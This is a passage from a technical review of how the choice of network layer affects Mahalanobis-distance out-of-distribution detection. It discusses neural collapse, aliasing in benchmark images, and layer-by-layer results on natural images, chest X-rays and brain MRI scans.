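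*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) names neural collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause of the tunnel. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020 for the last hidden layer. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, give its four properties:

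- The features of each class concentrate around the class mean.
- The class means lie at equal distances from their common centre and as far from one another as possible.
- The weights of the final layer line up with the class means.
- The network in effect assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

Feature collapse is a different problem from neural collapse. It occurs when a network maps an OOD input onto the features of ID inputs. As *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains, such an input has the same distance to every class mean as the ID inputs whose features it shares, so no distance or density score at that layer can detect it. Neural collapse makes the known clusters tighter, which helps only if new classes fall between the clusters rather than inside them.

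One way to prevent feature collapse is to train the network under a constraint on distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) states it for the hidden features h(x) as

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ d(x, x′),

where d measures a meaningful distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound stops the network from merging inputs that differ, and the upper bound stops it from overreacting to tiny changes. Standard classifiers come with no such guarantee.

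### Does compression help detection?

In most recent results, compression helps detect new classes. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four OOD datasets. Layers with stronger neural collapse were better at detecting new classes (correlation 0.77), but their features were worse for classifying those classes (correlation −0.60). Harun and colleagues then built networks that discourage collapse in one set of features and encourage it in a later set. In the VGG-17 version, average FPR95 over eight datasets was 87.6% with the less collapsed features and 65.1% with the more collapsed ones.

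Masarczyk and colleagues reach a similar result in *Unpacking Softmax* by changing how the network trains. Reducing the size of the class outputs at the start of training, for instance by raising the softmax temperature, makes the final network compress more. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 63.7% to 77.0%. With the two datasets swapped, it rose from 77.8% to 87.5%. Probes on the last layers of the more compressed networks were again worse at classifying unfamiliar data.

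Harun and colleagues used an energy score computed from the class outputs, and *Unpacking Softmax* used NECO, a detector designed around the geometry of neural collapse. The Mahalanobis score, which neither result uses, may benefit less from compression because it rescales every direction by its variance. If the covariance matrix is invertible, a layer with 512 features counts as 512 dimensions in the dilution formula even when ten directions hold almost all the variance, so compression does not reduce dilution.

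Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify DNA sequences and found that the Mahalanobis score became worse at detecting sequences from new classes with further training. Its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% at the end, while accuracy rose from 88.6% to nearly 100% on the training data and from 82.2% to 85.7% on the test data. Over the same period, the AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance rose to 69.0%. The researchers did not measure neural collapse, so the cause is uncertain, but the gap between the two scores suggests that the network still contained a usable signal that the plain score missed.

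Feature collapse may also explain why some architectures detect out-of-distribution inputs less well than others. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, averaged Mahalanobis scores over all the convolutional layers of networks that outline brain tumours. The overall AUROC was 95% for one architecture and 86% for another. They attribute the difference to feature collapse but did not test this separately.

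One study appears to contradict the claim that appearance changes fade with depth. Uselis and Oh compared clean and corrupted CIFAR images at each layer of a ResNet-18 and found that corruption generally affected the penultimate layer more than intermediate layers. They measured this effect both by the average squared Euclidean distance to the training images, relative to the distances among the training images, and by the change in each unit's distribution of activations.

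Part of the discrepancy may come from the measures, since neither accounts for correlations between features. Training images also lie close together in a compressed layer, so the same movement looks larger there. The severity of the corruptions matters too. Uselis and Oh used the strongest of five levels, at which networks make many more mistakes, and a network's prediction cannot change unless its penultimate features change. Fading is therefore plausible only for changes that leave the predictions largely unchanged. Smoke in a surgical video, for example, alters the colours of the image but can also hide the instruments.

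### What the explanation predicts, and where it is silent

If the explanation is right, a mild change of appearance should be easiest to detect before the late layers compress the features, while a severe one may be visible at every depth. The best layer should also depend on the task and the architecture. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel began at layer 17 in a ResNet-34 trained on all ten classes of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, but at layer 9 in one trained on three of the classes. In fully connected networks of different depths, it always began at the fourth layer, so extra layers only lengthened it. There is therefore little reason to expect a fixed recipe such as "use the third block" to carry over from one network to another. A classifier with only two classes, like the one in the pacemaker example, might lose information about appearance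 especially early.

Under this explanation, deep layers should be better at detecting a new class only if the known classes form tight clusters and the new class falls between them. The explanation gives no reason to expect this advantage when the network never learned to represent the new class's distinctive features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors built on familiar features consistently miss such anomalies. If the new object also shares many parts with a known class, a detector could mistake it for an ordinary member of that class.

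Loss and dilution can push the AUROC down to 50% but not below it, so they don't explain every result. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports AUROCs of 32% and 25% for brain recordings after a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. Lambert and colleagues tested the end of the encoder, the part of the network that condenses the image, and found an AUROC of 12% for scans of healthy brains but an average of 89% for artefacts and other distortions.

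An AUROC below 50% means that OOD inputs typically lie closer to the mean than ID inputs. This happens when their features vary less. With 64 Gaussian features, no shift in the mean and a variance 10% lower than in training, the AUROC would be about 34%. Reduced variation is a plausible cause in both cases, since a filtered signal lacks some of its usual waves and a healthy brain lacks a tumour, but neither paper tests it. Lambert and colleagues also estimated the covariance of up to 10,000 features from 200 scans, so errors in that estimate may have contributed. Reduced variation could also make a blurred image look more familiar at a shallow layer, because blur weakens edges.

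The explanation also does not cover a new class that differs from a known one only in texture, such as a zebra shown to a network trained on horses. The zebra is a semantic shift, so the working rule favours a deep layer, but shallow layers already register its stripes. If the training classes include tigers, stripes help with classification, so the network may carry information about them to its late layers, where the zebra may fall between clusters. If no training class depends on stripes, later layers may discard them and place the zebra among the horses, so that only a shallower layer could detect it.

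## Layer-by-layer tests on natural images

The 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score also contains an early test of how the choice of layer affects detection. Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to train a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They computed the score separately at successive blocks and plotted the AUROC for four kinds of unfamiliar image.

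Shallow features separated Tiny ImageNet (photographs from 200 classes) and LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene) from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did. They also did better on adversarial images, which are CIFAR-10 photographs with small pixel changes computed to make the network misclassify them. Lee and colleagues do not list SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, among the sets with this pattern. They report similar trends for a ResNet.

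The adversarial images fit the working rule. DeepFool, the attack used to make them, looks for a small change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary, and it cut the DenseNet's accuracy from 95.2% to 0.2%. The change alters the image's appearance but not the object it shows. The image's deep features move towards another class, where their distance to the nearest class mean may be ordinary, while its shallow features still reflect the altered pixels. Tiny ImageNet and LSUN are harder to explain by this rule because most of their classes are new.

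### Resizing artefacts in the test images

CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink or crop larger photographs to use them as OOD data. Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant did both for Tiny ImageNet and LSUN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), and many later papers reused their files. Lee and colleagues used the shrunken versions.

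*CSI* (2020) pointed out that these shrunken images contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. Suppose a 256 × 256 photograph is shrunk to 32 × 32, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one old pixel per block and discards the other 63. If the fine texture within a block varies independently from pixel to pixel with variance σ², the new pixel keeps all of that variance, whereas averaging the block would reduce it to σ²/64. Nearest-neighbour resizing therefore produces jagged edges and speckle, known as aliasing, which the first few layers of a network can easily detect.

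To show how little a detector needs to know about the objects, *CSI* uses a score with no neural network at all. It sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = the sum over neighbouring pixels i and j of (x_i − x_j)²,

and measures how far this total lies from the average for CIFAR-10 training images. The score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on the resized LSUN images and 90.5% on the resized ImageNet ones. On new versions of both sets, made with a sound resizing operation, it fell to 44.1% and 52.8%. It also scored only 52.1% on CIFAR-100, but 85.9% on SVHN, so house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in smoothness even without faulty resizing.

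*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tests the effect on detectors more directly. It shrinks the same 10,000 LSUN images by four methods and scores each version with a 34-layer ResNet. Nearest-neighbour resizing produces the most aliasing of the four. The table gives FPR95 in percent for three scores. The maximum softmax probability and the energy score use only the network's outputs. The Gram-matrix score checks whether the products of channel activations at many layers stay within the range seen in training.

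| Training set | Score | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrix | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
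| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrix | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |

With the CIFAR-10 network, the Gram-matrix score was almost perfect on the aliased images but had no advantage over the energy score on the cleaner ones. The scenes were the same, so the advantage came from the aliasing. Scores computed from this network's outputs changed by only a few points, which suggests that most of the trace of the aliasing had disappeared by the end of the network. With the CIFAR-100 network, however, the energy score worsened by about 30 points, so aliasing can evidently affect the outputs too.

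Neither paper repeats the block-by-block Mahalanobis comparison on corrected images, so it is unclear how much of the shallow layers' lead in 2018 came from aliasing. A comparison of results across papers hints that the lead would shrink. With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' full method, which combines layers, reached AUROCs of 99.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 99.7% on LSUN. For the same kind of network, *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* reports an AUROC of 88.2% for the Mahalanobis method on CIFAR-100, whose images have the same origin and size as CIFAR-10's. But CIFAR-100's classes also resemble CIFAR-10's more closely, which would make the task harder in any case.

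The cropped files had a different fault. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), every image had a black frame two pixels wide, apparently by mistake, and removing it changed the results of some methods, including the Mahalanobis detector.

Larger and newer collections also contain such traces. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained networks to tell which web-scale dataset an image came from. Their accuracy was 84% to 87% from the images themselves, and 88% to 89% from only the difference between each image and a copy shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels and enlarged again. The result shows that the images contain information about their source, but because these networks were trained specifically to recognise it, the result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier keeps that information in its shallow layers.

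### A detector that uses only an early layer

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, used features from an early layer instead of the final features. They averaged the absolute activations of each channel and fitted a one-class support vector machine rather than using the Mahalanobis distance. This machine draws a boundary around all the training features and ignores the class labels. They tried each layer and kept the one with the lowest detection error on an OOD dataset.

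Abdelzad and colleagues found that residual layer 13 was best in a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whether they chose the layer using Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, SVHN or iSUN, another set of scenes. Getting the same layer with SVHN matters because those images do not come from the faulty files. The best layer varied with the network and its training data. It was residual layer 9 when the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-100, and the second convolutional layer in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Abdelzad and colleagues describe the best layer as always a low-level one. That is clearly true of the VGG-16, but a 44-layer ResNet normally has 21 residual blocks, so layer 13 is past the middle if they were counting blocks.

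The table compares AUROCs in percent for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector uses late features and slightly perturbs the input, while the early-layer detector leaves the input unchanged.

| Network | OOD images | Late-layer Mahalanobis | Early-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44 | Tiny ImageNet | 73.8 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-44 | LSUN | 73.5 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-44 | SVHN | 96.6 | 98.7 |
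| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 | 95.9 |
| VGG-16 | LSUN | 95.5 | 98.2 |
| VGG-16 | SVHN | 91.6 | 97.3 |

These gaps combine the effects of the layer and the detector. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues show how much the detector alone can matter. They kept the Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer of a ResNet-34 and tuned nothing on OOD data. It beat ODIN, a score based on softmax confidence, on 12 of 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, but on only three when they used a tenth of the training images. They attribute the drop to the covariance estimate.

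The error curves over residual layers are better evidence because the detector stays the same and only the depth changes. But all the OOD sets in these experiments both contain new classes and look different from CIFAR-10. The curves show that middle or early layers suffice when images differ in both ways, but they don't show which layer would detect a new class in photographs of the same style.

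### Changes of age, brightness and style

A cleaner approach is to change one attribute and keep the classes the same, which is a covariate shift. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 to classify the gender of 26-year-olds from photos of their faces, then tested it on faces of progressively younger people, down to age one. They trained another ResNet-18 to classify gender from hand X-rays and varied the brightness in 16 steps.

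Without tuning on OOD data, the Mahalanobis score detected changes in brightness but not in age. Two scores based on the classifier's confidence detected both. Park and colleagues examined the penultimate features to find out why. As the faces became younger, their features moved into the space between the two classes, but most still overlapped with the training data. The features of brighter or darker X-rays moved both towards the middle and towards the outer edge of the clusters, where a distance-based score can detect them.

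Neither result quite fits the rule. Brightness is a typical low-level change, yet it was still detectable in the penultimate features of a network whose task did not require representing it. The features also responded to age, and the confidence scores could use that response, so the failure on age only appears to fit the rule. The Mahalanobis score missed the change because the two classes lay too close together, so a face moving away from one soon approached the other. The tight, well-separated clusters that help detect new classes therefore matter for detecting this change of appearance too.

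Park and colleagues found the opposite pattern in text. They trained a small transformer to classify book reviews from 2005 as positive or negative, then tested it on reviews from later years. The later reviews were farther from both classes and from the boundary between them, so the Mahalanobis score detected them while the confidence scores fell below an AUROC of 50%.

Yang and colleagues tested style on a much larger scale with ImageNet-OOD, the collection of new classes described in the first section. They applied nine detectors to 13 network architectures. Four detectors used the network's outputs and five, including the Mahalanobis score, used the penultimate features, so none used early layers. In a ResNet-50, they found greater sensitivity to style than to new classes at matched distances. This sensitivity therefore arose at the end of the network, where changes of appearance should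 have faded according to the rule.

Two smaller checks support the same conclusion. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the network's prediction unchanged but lowered the photograph's rank among the ImageNet-OOD images by 38% for one detector and 40% for another, which means it scored as much less familiar. Detectors also responded strongly to covariate shift when applied to networks with random weights, so a network's last layer can react to how an image looks even if the network has learned nothing about objects.

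These experiments don't compare layers at different depths, so a shallow layer might be even more sensitive to style. But they rule out the claim that late features are largely insensitive to appearance. Yang and colleagues also found that on ImageNet-OOD, the newer detectors were only slightly better than the maximum softmax probability at recognising new classes.

### Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet

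The comparison tables in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* give the clearest illustration for the Mahalanobis score itself. The table below shows AUROCs in percent for the penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, using the plain score and Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance.

| OOD images | Plain Mahalanobis score | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
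|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (similar new classes) | 46.9 | 71.1 |
| NINCO (similar new classes) | 61.3 | 81.9 |
| Textures | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 89.6 | 92.0 |

The plain Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer did well on the sets that look least like ImageNet but was no better than guessing on SSB-hard. The relative distance uses the same features and detects much of what the plain score misses, so these features are still useful for detecting new classes. A poor result at one layer can therefore come from the score rather than the features, and a sweep that uses only the plain score may underestimate deep layers.

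The paper's own detector uses a sparse autoencoder rather than a Mahalanobis score. The autoencoder represents a layer's activations with a small number of active features, and the detector compares these with the average for the predicted class. The layer-by-layer results, for a vision transformer, only partly follow the rule. Corrupted photographs were easier to detect before the final layer and NINCO was easiest at the final layer, as the rule predicts. Artistic renditions of the training classes were also easiest at the final layer, although the rule predicts an earlier layer for changes of appearance. Textures was easier to detect before the final layer, although the rule predicts the final layer for new classes.

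*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) tests the Mahalanobis distance at five levels of convolutional networks on a related problem, detecting defects in manufactured goods. It fits the distance to photographs of intact products, using networks pre-trained to classify other images. In a ResNet-18, the mean AUROC rose at every level, from 66.6% at the first to 88.3% at the fifth and deepest. In a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, it peaked at the fourth level, at 90.4% and 89.0%, and then fell by one or two points. The unweighted sum over all levels gave between 86.4% and 88.2%, slightly below the best single level in each network. Results varied considerably between products, but the standard errors of about 3 to 7 points were far smaller than the 20-point gap between the first level and the last two.

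Many of these defects, such as a scratch on a bottle, change an object's appearance but not what it is, yet shallow features detected them worst. One likely reason is that averaging dilutes a small scratch at a shallow layer, whereas a deep unit combines information from a large part of the image and may respond to the whole scratch. Another is that the networks were never trained to classify these products, so training had not made scratches on them irrelevant. Some defects, such as a missing or misplaced part, also change the object's structure rather than its texture.

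Some recent detectors are designed on the assumption that the rule holds. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) joins features from the second and fourth stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, reasoning that the second stage captures texture and the fourth captures meaning. The complete detector averages an AUROC of 94.8% over house numbers, random noise and 50 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100. However, Ray trained its last component partly on 5,000 other house-number images, so the average is weak evidence of what the second stage contributes. Adding a training loss that pulls each class's features together lowered the average to 93.7%, a small exception to the recent finding that compression helps.

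### How far the rule holds

On natural images, the rule is most convincing for faint pixel-level changes. Adversarial perturbations were easier to detect in shallow features, and aliasing greatly helped a score that uses many layers while barely affecting the CIFAR-10 network's outputs. The rule is less convincing for changes in brightness and style, which often remain visible in the penultimate features, and for small defects, which may be hard to detect in any other layer. The case for using deep layers to detect new classes rests largely on scores other than the Mahalanobis distance, such as those used by Guglielmo and Masana and by Harun and colleagues.

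One could run a decisive test with existing data by computing both the plain and the relative Mahalanobis distance at every block of a single ResNet-50, on the matched groups of new classes and artistic renditions that Yang and colleagues assembled. If the rule is right, detection should peak at an earlier block for the renditions than for the new classes. Until someone runs that comparison, a shallow layer's success on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence about new classes, because the new-class images nearly always differ from the training images in appearance as well.

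## Layer-by-layer tests in medical imaging

OOD sets of natural images usually differ from the training data in both class and appearance. Anthony and Kamnitsas avoided this in the first part of their work on chest X-rays by adding artificial shapes to ordinary test scans, so each OOD image had an ID counterpart that was identical except for the shape.

### Squares and rings

The scans came from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Anthony and Kamnitsas selected those that showed either an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung and trained a ResNet-18 on 90% of them to tell the two conditions apart. The remaining 10% served as ID test images. They made the OOD images by adding a grey square at a random position to copies of these test images. The square covered 10%, 7.5% or 5% of the image. They computed the Mahalanobis score after every module, meaning every operation, such as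 a convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU or pooling step. The AUROCs are averages over three training runs.

Larger squares were easier to detect. Detection worked best in the earlier layers and was poor at the last hidden layer. A VGG-16 gave similar results. The working rule predicts this pattern because a uniform square has sharp edges and no texture, which shallow channels register directly. The square also carries no information about the heart or the lungs, so nothing in training favours preserving it in later layers.

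The AUROC peaked at a different depth when a white ring replaced the square. Anthony and Kamnitsas also computed a weighted sum of scores from several layers, fitting the weights separately for each shape, and the weights fitted to one shape made the other harder to detect. Both shapes change the appearance of the same scans, so knowing that a shift affects appearance is not enough to choose the layer, even within a single network.

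### Pacemakers and unseen patient sex

The second part used real shifts. CheXpert's label for support devices does not distinguish pacemakers from other devices, so Anthony and Kamnitsas inspected half of the frontal scans by hand. They marked which had no device, which had a device of any kind and which definitely had a pacemaker, and kept unclear cases separate. They then trained networks on scans without devices to detect fluid around the lungs and used the pacemaker scans as OOD data. In another test, also on scans without devices, they trained only on men's scans and used women's scans as OOD data. Both are covariate shifts, because the possible answers stay the same.

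The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over five networks, each trained on a different 80% of the ID scans. The last two columns are for a plain sum of all the layers' scores, with and without the last hidden layer's.

| Network | OOD scans | Last hidden layer | Best single module | Sum of all layers | Sum without last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pacemakers | 57.1 | 75.1 (module 51) | 64.5 | 71.4 |
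| ResNet-18 | Women | 55.6 | 72.2 (module 44) | 64.3 | 70.3 |
| VGG-16 | Pacemakers | 55.8 | 76.4 (module 40) | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| VGG-16 | Women | 55.2 | 76.3 (module 43) | 63.0 | 66.7 |

At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis score did no better than the classifier's confidence, which reached AUROCs of 56.6% to 58.4%. Using a different module of the same trained network raised the AUROC by 17 to 21 points, so a researcher who tested only the last hidden layer would wrongly conclude that the method barely works on these scans.

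These gains are an upper bound, because Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the best module, which they call an oracle, by looking at the OOD scans. With dozens of modules to choose from, chance may explain a little of the gain, but hardly 17 points. The bigger problem is that someone who doesn't know which shift to expect can't tell whether module 51 or module 44 would work better. Even the oracle is a weak detector, because it ranks about one in four pairs of scans in the wrong order.

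Adding the last hidden layer's score to the sum lowered the AUROC by 1.4 to 6.9 points. The sum uses raw scores, so this layer may have dominated it, whereas one weak score among dozens would hardly matter if all of them had equal influence. If training has confined each class to a few directions in that layer, an ordinary new scan can have a very large Mahalanobis distance along the other directions.

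The real shifts were easier to detect in layers before the last hidden layer, but not in early layers. A ResNet-18 has between 60 and 70 modules, depending on whether one counts those in its shortcut connections, so module 44 is about two-thirds of the way through and module 51 is at three-quarters or later. The convolutional part of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation has 44 modules, so modules 40 and 43 would be at its end, just before the fully connected layers.

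Anthony and Kamnitsas built a detector with several branches, each summing the scores from one quarter of the network, and its results show the same trend. For pacemakers in the ResNet-18, the AUROC rose from 61.9% in the first branch to 66.2%, 69.6% and finally 76.1%. For women's scans, the third branch was best, though sometimes only slightly. In a variant that used only ReLU outputs and slightly perturbed the input, the third branch scored 72.1% and the fourth 71.4%. In the VGG-16, the last branch detected both shifts best.

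In a ResNet-18, the last hidden layer is the average of the final block's output, so the fall from 75.1% to 57.1% for pacemakers must happen within the last few blocks. This classifier kept information about appearance until close to the end, although one with only two classes might be expected to lose it early.

One possible reason for the late peak is that a pacemaker consists of a metal case and long leads, and a deep unit may respond to the whole arrangement, as it may to a whole scratch on a manufactured product. Patients with pacemakers also tend to be older and to have heart disease, so the score may detect more than the device.

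### Why scores improve after a ReLU

For both the artificial shapes and the real shifts, the AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation before it. Much of this difference comes from averaging each channel over its grid.

A convolution computes each output cell as a fixed weighted sum of nearby input cells, using the same weights everywhere away from the borders. The average of an output channel is therefore a weighted sum of the input channels' averages, plus a constant. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Apart from small effects at the borders and from positions that some convolutions skip, both operations are linear in the averaged features, so neither can increase an unfamiliar scan's Mahalanobis distance.

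A ReLU can change the Mahalanobis distance because it acts on every cell before the averaging. Suppose a channel's cells are close to −1 before the ReLU on ordinary scans, and the channel's mean has a standard deviation of 0.2 from scan to scan. If an artefact raises 5% of the cells to +2, the mean rises by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. This is less than one standard deviation and adds only about 0.6 to the squared distance if the channel is uncorrelated with the others.

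After the ReLU, the ordinary cells are all close to 0, and the artefact raises the mean by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If the mean has a standard deviation of 0.02 on ordinary scans, the artefact shifts it by five standard deviations and adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The ReLU has removed the ordinary variation among negative values, which had hidden the artefact. But it also completely removes any artefact that only makes negative cells more negative.

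Two papers can report different results for what they both describe as the same layer if one uses the features after a convolution and the other uses the features after the ReLU that follows.

### FRODO and a peak in the middle

In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) had earlier compared five depths of a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays. The name stands for "free rejection of out-of-distribution samples", where "free" means that the method needs no changes to the network and no OOD training examples. They trained the network on 38,353 frontal scans to detect emphysema. At each depth, they averaged the channels and measured the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean for all the training scans, regardless of diagnosis.

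The ID test set contained 21,176 frontal scans from the same public collection. The OOD set contained 14,821 X-rays from the researchers' own institution, including side views of the chest, other body parts, and frontal scans that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose up to the third depth, where it reached 99%, and then fell. A score based on the classifier's confidence reached 80%.

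The third depth is the end of the second main stage of the ResNet-50, after 7 of its 16 blocks, so this peak came clearly earlier than those for pacemakers and women's scans. Heads, arms and legs are new kinds of object for a network that has seen only chests, so a deeper layer should work better under the working rule. Çallı and colleagues suggest that the third depth is where the network shifts from describing the input to specialising in its task. Their suggestion resembles the idea of a "tunnel" of late layers that add little accuracy.

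Dilution could explain part of the fall after the peak. The third depth has 512 channels and the fifth has 2,048. Under the approximate AUROC formula for Gaussian features, a shift that gives an AUROC of 99% with 512 features gives only about 90% with 2,048. Dilution cannot explain the rise before the peak, because the number of channels also grows there, from 64 to 512.

The experiment's main weakness, which Çallı and colleagues acknowledge, is that the ID and OOD scans came from different sources. A middle layer may have detected how the institution's machines process images as well as the body part in view. The errors also suggest that this layer responds to more than anatomy. Side views of the chest were the hardest OOD images to recognise, although the method still caught 90% of them. Many of the ordinary chest scans it wrongly rejected had artefacts, foreign objects or a badly framed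 X-ray beam.

### One layer or all layers for brain scans

Lambert and colleagues compared single-layer and multi-layer scores on a much wider range of shifts. They trained six networks to outline tumours in brain MRI scans, using 651 patients for training, 200 for fitting the detectors and 400 as ID test cases. The OOD data comprised 20 sets with 7,796 scans:

- Eleven sets were altered copies of the 400 test scans, with distortions such as noise, simulated movement and adversarial changes.
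- Three sets contained other types of brain scan, including CT.
- Four sets contained diagnoses that were absent from training, namely strokes, white matter lesions, brains after epilepsy surgery, and healthy brains.
- Two sets showed the abdomen or the lower spine.

A further 74 scans, used as a control, showed the same kind of brain tumour as the training data but came from another centre. The networks outlined these tumours as accurately as those in the ID test scans, so a useful detector should accept them, giving an AUROC near 50%.

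One score is the Mahalanobis distance at the end of the encoder, computed after the repeated average pooling used in the earlier work on lung scans. In this comparison, FRODO averages each channel over the whole scan, computes a distance at every convolutional layer and takes the mean. Lambert and colleagues also computed the first score at every convolutional layer, so the effect of using more layers can be separated from the effect of the pooling. The table gives AUROCs in percent for an Attention U-Net, the most accurate of the six networks.

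| Scans | Encoder end only | Same recipe at all layers | FRODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts and other distortions | 89 | 92 | 95 |
| Other types of brain scan | 97 | 96 | 99 |
| Unseen diagnoses | 28 | 58 | 92 |
| Other body parts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All 20 OOD sets | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| Control | 42 | 40 | 45 |

Using more layers helped detect artefacts mainly when the change was fine-grained. With the encoder-end recipe, the AUROC rose from 80% to 100% for noise, from 86% to 100% for spikes (an artefact that covers the scan with stripes) and from 89% to 95% for adversarial changes. It fell slightly for simulated movement, from 76% to 71%. The gains for noise and spikes fit the rule, because both artefacts alter the small patterns that shallow layers respond to. Reduced resolution fits less well, because it also affects fine detail, yet the AUROC stayed at 55% with all layers and FRODO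 reached only 73%. As with blur, reduced variation in the shallow features may make these scans appear in-distribution.

The largest difference was for unseen diagnoses, where FRODO led by 64 points. Applying the same method at all layers accounts for 30 of those points, and replacing partial pooling with a full average, which also makes the covariance matrix much smaller, accounts for the other 34. About half of the gap therefore comes from how the score pools each layer rather than which layers it uses.

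The amount of data probably matters here, because Lambert and colleagues had only 200 scans to estimate the larger covariance matrix from. González, Gotkowski and colleagues designed the encoder-end score. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), they cut every scan into overlapping patches and used each patch as a training point, which gives many more points than scans. They report that the score detected OOD scans reliably in all their tests, including one with patients whose pneumonia was not caused by Covid-19.

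### Do the unseen diagnoses refute the rule?

The end of the encoder is roughly the middle of the network, so its AUROC of 28% for unseen diagnoses is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that deep features are best for new kinds of object. The encoder feeds a decoder, which expands the condensed scan into an outline of the tumour. In a U-Net, shortcuts also carry shallow features directly to the decoder, so information missing at the end of the encoder can still reach the penultimate layer.

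Two other scores in the comparison, neither of them a Mahalanobis distance, both used the penultimate layer but differed in which kind of shift they detected better. The first averages the features within each region that the network has outlined and compares the direction of the result with the training average. Its AUROC was 86% for unseen diagnoses and 70% for artefacts, which is consistent with the rule. The second summarises how the channels vary together across the scan, and its AUROC was 59% for unseen diagnoses and 86% for artefacts.

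The diagnoses probably do not count as semantic shifts either. The network's task is to mark which parts of a scan belong to a tumour. In a scan of a healthy brain or a stroke, no part does, so the correct output uses only labels from training. By the formal definition these are covariate shifts, like the pacemaker, although a radiologist would call a stroke something new.

Differences between scanners could also explain part of FRODO's 92%, because the four sets came from other research projects. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) note a similar problem in their own benchmark, where the scans of healthy brains also differed from the training data in scanner manufacturer and protocol and were taken without a contrast agent.

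They also tested a detector that uses no network. After standardising each scan's resolution and brightness range, they counted how many of its points fell into each brightness band, reduced these counts with PCA and computed a Mahalanobis distance. They call the image the "zeroth" layer. Across 13 tests on CT and MRI scans, the detector's average FPR95 was 25%, compared with 31% for the best of six established methods. The tests included new scanners, other patient groups and other parts of the body. A detector can therefore flag many unfamiliar scans from brightness alone, without recognising any disease.

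Lambert and colleagues' control set is some evidence against this explanation. FRODO's AUROC on it was 45%, so it did not flag scans of the familiar disease as unusual just because they came from another centre. But the control set has only 74 scans, all from one collection, and the scans with unseen diagnoses may differ more from the training data in how they were made. The multi-layer version of the score based on how channels vary together reached 84% on the control set, so the features did contain traces of the change of centre, which makes that score's 92% for unseen diagnoses harder to interpret.

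The control result also fits poorly with the other half of the rule. A change of centre is a typical change of appearance, yet FRODO did not detect it, even though it includes all the shallow convolutional layers. The scans may have been too similar after preprocessing. In an application, it is better not to flag these scans, because the network worked well on them.

FRODO averages over all layers, so its success doesn't show which layers helped detect unseen diagnoses, or that shallow layers are better for this. The experiment does show that features from a deep, heavily condensed layer do not automatically reveal a new disease.

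### Recent comparisons

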